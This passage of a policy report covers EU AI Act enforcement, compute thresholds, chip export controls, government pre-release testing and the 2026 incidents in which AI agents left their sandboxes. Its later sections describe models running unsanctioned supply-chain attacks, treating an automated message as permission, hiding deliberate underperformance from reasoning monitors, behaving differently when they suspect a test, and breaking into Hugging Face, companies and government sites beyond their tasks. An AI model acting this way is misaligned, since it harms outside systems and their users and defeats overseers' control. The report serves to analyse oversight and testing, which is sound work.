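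That would require more staff than the AI Office has. In June 2026 it had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It has requests out to more than 30 companies, so it has little more than one safety specialist per company. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, Lawfare reports. The office can draw on expertise from ENISA, the scientific panel and outside contractors, but it still needs its own staff who can judge the quality of the companies' answers.

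The office is also open to political pressure because it belongs to the Commission, which negotiates trade with Washington and promotes Europe's own AI industry. Help Net Security expects enforcement to add to existing tension with American companies (*EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The New York Times reported that the commissioners had not decided whether to tighten regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow (summarised in Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Virkkunen says the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

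Other critics think the Act is too demanding for European companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. They feared that complicated and overlapping rules would make Europe fall behind American and Chinese companies. When Meta refused to sign the code, it similarly argued that the code would stunt European businesses that wanted to build on frontier models.

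The complaint has some merit against the Act as a whole, and the omnibus partly addressed it. It is weaker against the duties for systemic risk, because few European companies train models large enough to fall under them. Mistral, the best-known one that might, signed the code anyway. If the most advanced models are developed elsewhere, these duties fall mostly on foreign developers. European firms would suffer mainly if those developers decided to stay out of the European market because of the duties.

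### Withholding a model from Europe

A company that never offers a model in the EU generally escapes these duties for that model. In 2024 Meta kept some of its models, those that could process images, out of the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU but another company builds the model into a product there anyway, that company, which may be European, takes on the developer's duties.

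Avoiding a fine would be a poor reason to leave the European market. A company with revenue of $68 billion that earned a fifth of it in Europe (an invented share) would lose $13.6 billion in sales by leaving for a year, nearly seven times the largest possible fine. A year's absence costs more than one maximum fine whenever a company earns more than 3 per cent of its revenue in Europe. The leading developers also have to write safety frameworks for California, so leaving Europe would save them only part of the cost of compliance.

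Delaying a model's European release is more tempting, because the company could sell the new model elsewhere and keep selling the older one in Europe, losing only the customers who won't wait. It would still have to answer the AI Office's questions about the older model, but if the new one worried the office, there would be no product to restrict. The Commission has declined to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are available in the EU, so outsiders can't easily tell how common such delays are.

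Withholding a model from Europe protects Europeans from some misuse, because fewer people there can use it. It does much less against loss of control, since an agent with internet access can reach a European server from a data centre in the United States. OpenAI's agents were able to use the wiki in Graz whether or not its administrators were OpenAI customers.

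## Limits based on computing power

The European and American laws on advanced AI cover models based mainly on how much computation was used to train them. Europe's threshold is 10^25 FLOP and California's is 10^26. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were below California's threshold, including some that had advanced the frontier.

### Why regulators count operations

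To regulate dangerous models, officials must first identify them, preferably before they exist. Training computation helps because a developer must reserve its chips in advance, so it can estimate the total before training ends and often before it starts. Nobody can measure the model's abilities at that point. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues that laws use compute thresholds mainly because they are an easy, though imperfect, way to spot potentially dangerous systems early.

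Computation is also expensive. In training, a chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^26 operations would take 25,000 of these chips almost four months. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $140 million. A threshold this high leaves out universities, hobbyists and most start-ups. Outsiders can also sometimes check how much computation a developer used, because a company that rents out chips knows how many each customer used. CSIS notes that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have placed duties on these providers as well as on developers. SB 53 places no such duties on providers.

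More computation used to be a good sign of greater ability, since developers improved their models largely by making them bigger and training them on more data. It was always a weaker sign of danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", because it measures ability indirectly, and ability is itself an indirect measure of risk. The paper supports using computation to decide which models need a closer look, but not to decide whether a risk is acceptable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) likewise describes the threshold as an initial filter.

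The main thresholds are these:

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | In force |
| EU guidelines on what counts as a general-purpose model | 10^23, if the model can generate language, images or video | In force |
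| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force |
| New York and Illinois laws | Nearly the same definition as California's | Due to apply from January 2027 |

President Biden's executive order required developers of models above the threshold to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests. It set a much lower threshold for biological models out of concern that a small, specialised model could be dangerous. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, but CSIS traces the high thresholds in later American bills to the order.

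The European threshold is easier to adjust than California's. A model above it is presumed to pose a systemic risk, but the developer can try to rebut that presumption. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, or change the threshold without a new law. In California, only the legislature can change the number. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend updates, according to the National Law Review.

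### How to estimate a training run

For most language models, a short formula gives the approximate amount of computation:

C = 6ND

The number of operations needed to train a model is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of words that the model processes during training). For each token, the model uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

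A model with 10^12 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens of training data would therefore take

6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations.

A model trained with nine times the computing power of the European threshold would still fall 10 per cent below the Californian one. The EU would presume that it posed a systemic risk, while California would not count it as a frontier model.

The formula covers only pre-training, but SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If those stages took more than a ninth as much computation as pre-training, the model in the example would cross California's threshold. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N counts only the parameters in use. If the model in the example used a tenth of its parameters for each token, pre-training would take 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the European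 threshold.

SB 53's definition does not mention distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model can acquire much of the larger one's ability, but the statute does not clearly count the computation used to train the larger model. A developer can also get better answers from a model by using more computation for each request, which a training threshold does not count.

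### How efficiency gains erode a fixed threshold

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. To measure this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into a single scale of ability, which allowed them to compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that efficiency improved about sixfold a year. Anthropic's policy assumes a threefold gain in a normal year. The table shows how much computation it would take to reach an ability that once required 10^26 operations:

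| | Sixfold gain each year | Threefold gain each year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

A model of this ability would drop below the European threshold after about 15 months at the sixfold rate, or a little over two years at the threefold rate. Either way, a threshold set to catch a particular danger would soon miss new models that posed the same danger.

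The most capable models are not always the ones trained with the most computation. This weakens the usual defence of a fixed threshold, which is that the leading companies use the computation they save to train larger models, so the most capable models stay above it. For example, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' improved methods.

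Reinforcement learning has weakened the link further. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives the example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored lower, at 137 compared with 149. The companies use different data to measure prediction, and the index scores come from different test set-ups, so small gaps may mean little.

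### What Anthropic's disclosure means for the law

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer responded to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for pacing AI development. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he stated that training most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 operations, and he credited rapid progress in algorithms, as Radar Digital reports. Many of the models used "considerably less", and the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

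Outsiders had guessed much higher. Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the same discussion, had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 but lowered his estimate after the disclosure. Four days before Kaplan's post, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had associated leading models with roughly 10^27. A regulator without access to a company's records could easily overestimate computing power in the same way.

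Anthropic's duties in California depend on whether the law covers the company as well as whether it covers a particular model. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, one model using more than 10^26 operations, and the definition has no time limit. Anthropic is almost certainly covered, since Kaplan's "most" implies that some of its models exceeded that threshold, and Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably did. Its revenue also makes it a large developer.

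But most of the duties concern only frontier models, so a Claude model below the threshold would escape them:

| Duty | Claude model below 10^26 |
|---|---|
| SB 53: publish and follow a safety framework | Anthropic must have one, but it need not cover this model |
| SB 53: transparency report at release | Not required |
| SB 53: summary of risks from internal use | Not required for this model |
| SB 53: report critical safety incidents | Not required if only this model was involved |
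| EU AI Act: duties for systemic risk | Apply if the model is above 10^25 or the Commission designates it |

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, so the attorney general might struggle to sue over a misleading statement about a smaller model. Readers may notice no difference, because Anthropic publishes system cards and risk reports under its voluntary policy anyway, but many people assume the law requires this for smaller models too. A new developer whose models were all trained with less than 10^26 operations would have no obligations under SB 53, however capable the models were and however much the developer earned.

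The EU AI Act has a smaller gap than rules with a threshold of 10^26 operations, because its threshold is 10^25. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 on other grounds, including its test results and its number of business users. But the Commission would first have to learn that the model was dangerous, which is the problem the threshold was meant to solve.

### Revenue, research spending and measured ability

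According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, California's reviewers must consider three practical qualities of any new definition: whether developers can tell early if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computation does well on the first two but is harder for outsiders to verify, as the mistaken estimates of Claude's training show.

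Revenue is easier to verify than computing power because accountants already audit it, and a revenue test spares small firms. But a test like the one in SB 53 also exempts a well-funded start-up that has sold little so far.

A spending test would cover that company. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. In June, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposed covering developers that build models that took more than 10^25 FLOP and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The lower compute threshold would also cover models like those in Kaplan's disclosure if they took more than 10^25 FLOP.

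Leading companies now easily meet a $1 billion spending test. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But a spending test, like a compute threshold, can become less effective over time. If it costs less each year to build a model with a given dangerous ability, later companies can build one without spending enough to be covered.

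Regulators could also look at all the computation a company uses for research. Companies run many experiments to find better training methods, and each can be far below 10^25. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45.

If AI quadruples the amount of research labour while computation stays fixed, progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. If research computation also quadruples, progress becomes four times as fast. These figures depend on assumed exponents. Tadepalli concludes that a large part of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from extra computation, and that this favours rules restricting computation. Such rules would apply to a company's internal work whether or not it ever released a model.

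A model's measured ability is closest to what regulators care about. Anthropic concedes in its proposal that a threshold based on ability may make sense later, because dangerous models may eventually need less computation. But a developer can't know a model's test results before training it, and a company that runs its own tests has a reason not to draw out the model's full abilities.

Compute thresholds are therefore best used to decide who has to test, and the test results should decide which safeguards are necessary. The threshold has to be low for this to work, because a dangerous model could escape testing if it were too high. Setting it too low would mainly waste some testers' time. David Sacks argued that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs could burden smaller developers and give better-funded labs an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold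 Could Raise Costs* (2026). This is a fair objection to a threshold based on compute alone, but it is much weaker against Anthropic's combined threshold, which would exempt developers with modest revenue and research spending.

### Chip exports

The United States also limits access to computing power to hold back rival countries. Since October 2022 it has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Officials can refuse a licence before anyone trains a model, which makes this a much stronger power than any in SB 53. The controls restrict foreign buyers but let American developers buy as many chips as they can afford.

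The controls on China have not tightened steadily. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The older controls dealt mainly with where a chip was shipped, so a Chinese company could rent chips in another country and train a model on them over the internet. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began to address this gap.

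The US Commerce Department issued a new rule on 16 November, after a scandal involving Nvidia (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, 2026). The rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The five are Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, while members of Congress were examining whether officials had mishandled an investigation into diverted chips (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). It is too early to know whether the rule works.

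The best evidence on the older controls is indirect. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. This suggests that chips are the main constraint, as one would expect if the controls were working. But the estimate covers only two sites, leaves out the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, and cannot show how many chips China would have had without the controls.

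A shortage of chips mostly delays rivals rather than stopping them. The Horinger site has seven per cent, or about a fourteenth, of the computing power of Colossus 2. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the computation needed for a given ability falls to a fourteenth in about 18 months. If it improves threefold, this takes almost two and a half years. A developer limited to Horinger could therefore match what Colossus 2 makes possible today in roughly 18 months to two and a half years, if it had access to equally good methods. American companies could use the time to make their own models safer, but the export rules do not require them to.

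## Government testing of models before release

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models before release. They need a company's cooperation to access an unreleased model and cannot delay its release. In 2026, UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often attacked targets outside its task in simulated tests. OpenAI knew about this behaviour when it released the model.

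### The British and American testers

The British government founded its institute, UK AISI, in November 2023, and it began testing unreleased models within a few months. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). *Updates on AISI's work* describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. The institute also has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A company that gives the institute access voluntarily can release the model without waiting for the test results.

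The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release, but no federal law requires developers to sign such agreements. In late 2024, it and the UK AI Safety Institute jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

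The company decides how much access testers get and for how long. UK AISI tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so it could see what the model itself would attempt, which an ordinary customer could not. Testing time can be very short. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days with Astra, but only two days of fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read.

The European Commission can demand access to a model under the AI Act. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has proposed a bill that would make access mandatory.

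### From a reporting duty to an unpublished framework

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the US government on their training plans, their safety tests and how they protected their models' weights. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers did not have to hand over their models or wait for approval. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

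For more than a year after that, federal testing depended on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 the White House drafted an order that would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14 days (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The White House invited AI executives to the signing, then abruptly postponed it (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). On 2 June Trump signed a nearly identical order that cut the period to 30 days.

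The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The 30 days come before the developer releases a model to "trusted partners", organisations that receive it early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The order does not mention CAISI, but it requires the agencies to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. It also states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

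*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the White House had finished its framework for voluntary safety tests of AI models by 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Officials went through the framework with several companies on 4 August, but the White House had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026). It was still secret on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

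People briefed on the framework described its contents to Axios. A covered model is closed (the company keeps the weights to itself), has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a national security risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. While the government reviews a model, the company must limit its employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. The framework is one of the few American measures that restrict what a company does with a model internally, but its restrictions last a month at most and apply only to companies that take part.

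The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials can examine these models after release without asking permission, but a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Testing before release therefore matters more for a dangerous open model than for a closed one.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outsider with the relevant expertise can catch its mistakes. The paper recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. There is a good argument for keeping the test itself secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on a published one. It is harder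 to justify keeping the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing trusted partners secret.

It is less clear whether companies felt free to refuse. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that participation may be nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The pressure was probably strong in August, when the leading labs had just admitted to the break-ins. But the cut from 90 days to 30 suggests that the companies had some bargaining power.

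### What the UK institute found in GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI gave Astra cybersecurity exercises in which other AI models simulated everything the model interacted with. The institute wanted to know whether Astra would stay within the exercise or carry out a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people's systems depend on. The attacks affected no real systems, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, gives the main results:

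| Model and test | Runs with a full attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, on a smaller set of tests | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack | 26 of 50 |
| The same ten scenarios, with clearer limits on the task | 4 of 49 |

Clearer instructions reduced the rate in the ten worst scenarios from 52 to 8 per cent, so vague wording accounted for much of the behaviour. But Astra had often recognised that it might be exceeding its task. It frequently asked for permission but received only an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this message as approval, even after noting that no human had written it.

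OpenAI had published some of UK AISI's findings on 3 September, the day it released the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. These figures are much lower than those UK AISI published on 28 September and may come from a different mix of scenarios.

The finding does not seem to have delayed the release. OpenAI had already held back parts of Astra's development and release, but *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes this to OpenAI's own safety framework and does not mention any government. OpenAI released the model with its classifiers on and monitored all use that involved tools, so customers would be less likely than the institute to see a successful attack. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on the day UK AISI published its results, but reportedly because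 of researchers' concerns.

The test challenged what OpenAI said about the model. OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". It had given both models the chance to pursue off-limits targets during very hard exercises. Sol did so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. Those results suggested that the problem was improving, but UK AISI found that Astra attacked far more often than Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

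### Flaws that companies fixed

Government testers argue that they find weaknesses companies have missed, in time to fix them. Anthropic gave the British and American institutes access to prototypes of its safeguards before deploying them. In September 2025 it said that the testers had found several ways around its classifiers, and that in response it had patched some weaknesses and redesigned part of the system. The same month, OpenAI said that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes.

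CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning of them. But the product was already on sale by then, so the example is better evidence for outside testing in general than for testing before release.

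A government body can also compare models from competing companies, which are unlikely to show each other their unreleased work. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. The institute has also estimated that recent open models match the cyber abilities of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Governments can use this gap to estimate how long they have to prepare before anyone can download a model with a given ability.

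The companies and the testers both have an interest in saying their collaboration works. Most of the known fixes concern filters and software bugs, which a company can repair quickly and would want to repair anyway. Astra's tendency to exceed its instructions was harder to fix, and fixing it fully might have required more training and delayed the launch.

### When a model recognises the test

A test is informative only if the model would behave much the same way outside it. UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

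A model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic examined the model's internal states to find cases where the suspicion affected its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse.

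A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model attacks outside targets in 10 per cent of runs when it thinks the situation is real, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 test runs, it would attack in about 4 of the other 40. The testers would report an attack rate of 0.4 per cent instead of the true 10 per cent.

The 29.2 per cent figure could also overstate the danger, if Astra attacked only when it had good reason to think nobody could be hurt. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation.

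*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks the setting is simulated. The advice follows a UK AISI test in July 2026 in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulations, the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

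Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of alignment when a model recognises that it is being evaluated. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But in 41 per cent of samples across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 28 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that it could infer little from the low rates of misbehaviour about whether the model was aligned.

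Testers rely on the model's written reasoning to notice such suspicions, but this method is becoming less reliable. UK AISI estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems with a "time horizon" (a measure of difficulty) of about 31 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was under 4 minutes. OpenAI also told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. A model that hid its abilities without being told to could appear too weak to need strong safeguards.

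### Testing a model that is already in use

A company's staff may use a model for months before its release, and a test shortly before release can't prevent harm during that time. OpenAI was already training Astra in July 2026 and let employees use versions of it as coding agents before the September launch. Each version first had to pass alignment tests, but OpenAI designed those tests and judged the results itself.

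Axios reports that the White House encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Officials then examine nearly the same model that customers will get, whereas an earlier version might behave quite differently. But the developer has less time to correct a serious fault, and may already have planned the launch. The framework's limits on employees' access also start only with the review, by which time the model may have been working on the company's own code for months. Earlier access to internal models would help, but testers would then have to assess a model that was still changing.

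## The 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The companies did not intend this, and the known damage was limited, but the incidents are the best evidence so far of how safety frameworks, reporting laws and official powers work when a model acts outside its developer's control.

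### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face to look for answers to a test (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The test, run that month, measured how well the models could find and exploit security flaws. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, and the other was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI left out safeguards that customers' versions have. It relied on a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the models off the internet, but the models got out.

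In a technical report published in August, OpenAI traced the problem back to May:

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team noticed some of this around the same time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal software service | After an alarm, on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI shut the service down and blocked the flaws it had found |
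| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests the day before |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's live systems | Hugging Face detected the intruder and stopped it |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own cloud systems | After another alarm, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |

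OpenAI had two good opportunities to prevent the attack. In June its staff traced the alarm to the hacking test and saw that the agents were leaving each other messages. In early July they found that agents had taken over the internal service, but the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the significance of the messages. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives about weak monitoring.

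OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the internal use of its best models and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools, and it watched some of its own agents less closely than its customers' agents. According to the technical report, the protections in OpenAI's commercial products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

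METR counted about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face over six days and some 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. The Record reports that Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and data it hosts. When its security team tried to analyse the attack with leading AI models, the models' safety filters blocked part of the work, so the team used open models instead.

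Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected headlines' description of the agents as "rogue". He said in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the agent had done what it was asked to do and had cheated. This is a fair account of why the agent acted as it did, but it offers little reassurance about control, because OpenAI had not asked for an attack on another company and didn't know that one was happening.

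The independent review covered only part of this history. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the June decision to let the test continue, or the days OpenAI took to discover what its agents had done. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account for both of these.

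### Government websites and a second escape

OpenAI kept searching its records and acknowledged dozens more incidents, several of them cyberattacks. Some of the incidents affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents posted ChatGPT users' private images online, according to Kahn (2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

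On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its agents had collected public data from the US Census Bureau and from two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that OpenAI found no sign that the agents had entered SEC accounts or changed anything. Agents did post the SEC data elsewhere online, which went beyond their instructions. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that agents also found keys that give software access to Department of Education data, but gathered only public information.

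Transluce, an independent research lab, found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department found no effect on its systems. Transluce also traced suspicious activity on sites belonging to the Justice and Commerce Departments and five states, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. Outsiders can only follow the traces that agents leave in public, while the developer has the records that would show whose agents they were. Former officials had warned in August that government systems could face such intrusions (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*).

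The most recent incident did less harm but was more worrying. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot. It was the first escape OpenAI had reported since announcing stronger controls in August, and the company admitted that it had "exposed a gap" in them. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, a kill switch also failed. Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend. OpenAI had not responded to this finding when Kahn wrote about it.

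### Four incidents at Anthropic

On 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began checking the records of about 141,000 test runs. By the next day it had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected by mistake. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, though it could reach only two at first, and neither had noticed anything.

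The damage varied. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. Anthropic later said the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed within about an hour, and used what it obtained to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

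The search had missed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic discovered this only in August, while gathering records for METR, after it had released Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

In July Anthropic attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational mistakes, and was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped by itself. But when staff reran that model from points in the original record, it continued the attack in most cases, so it may have stopped the first time only by luck. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models had been misaligned, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue and taking harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

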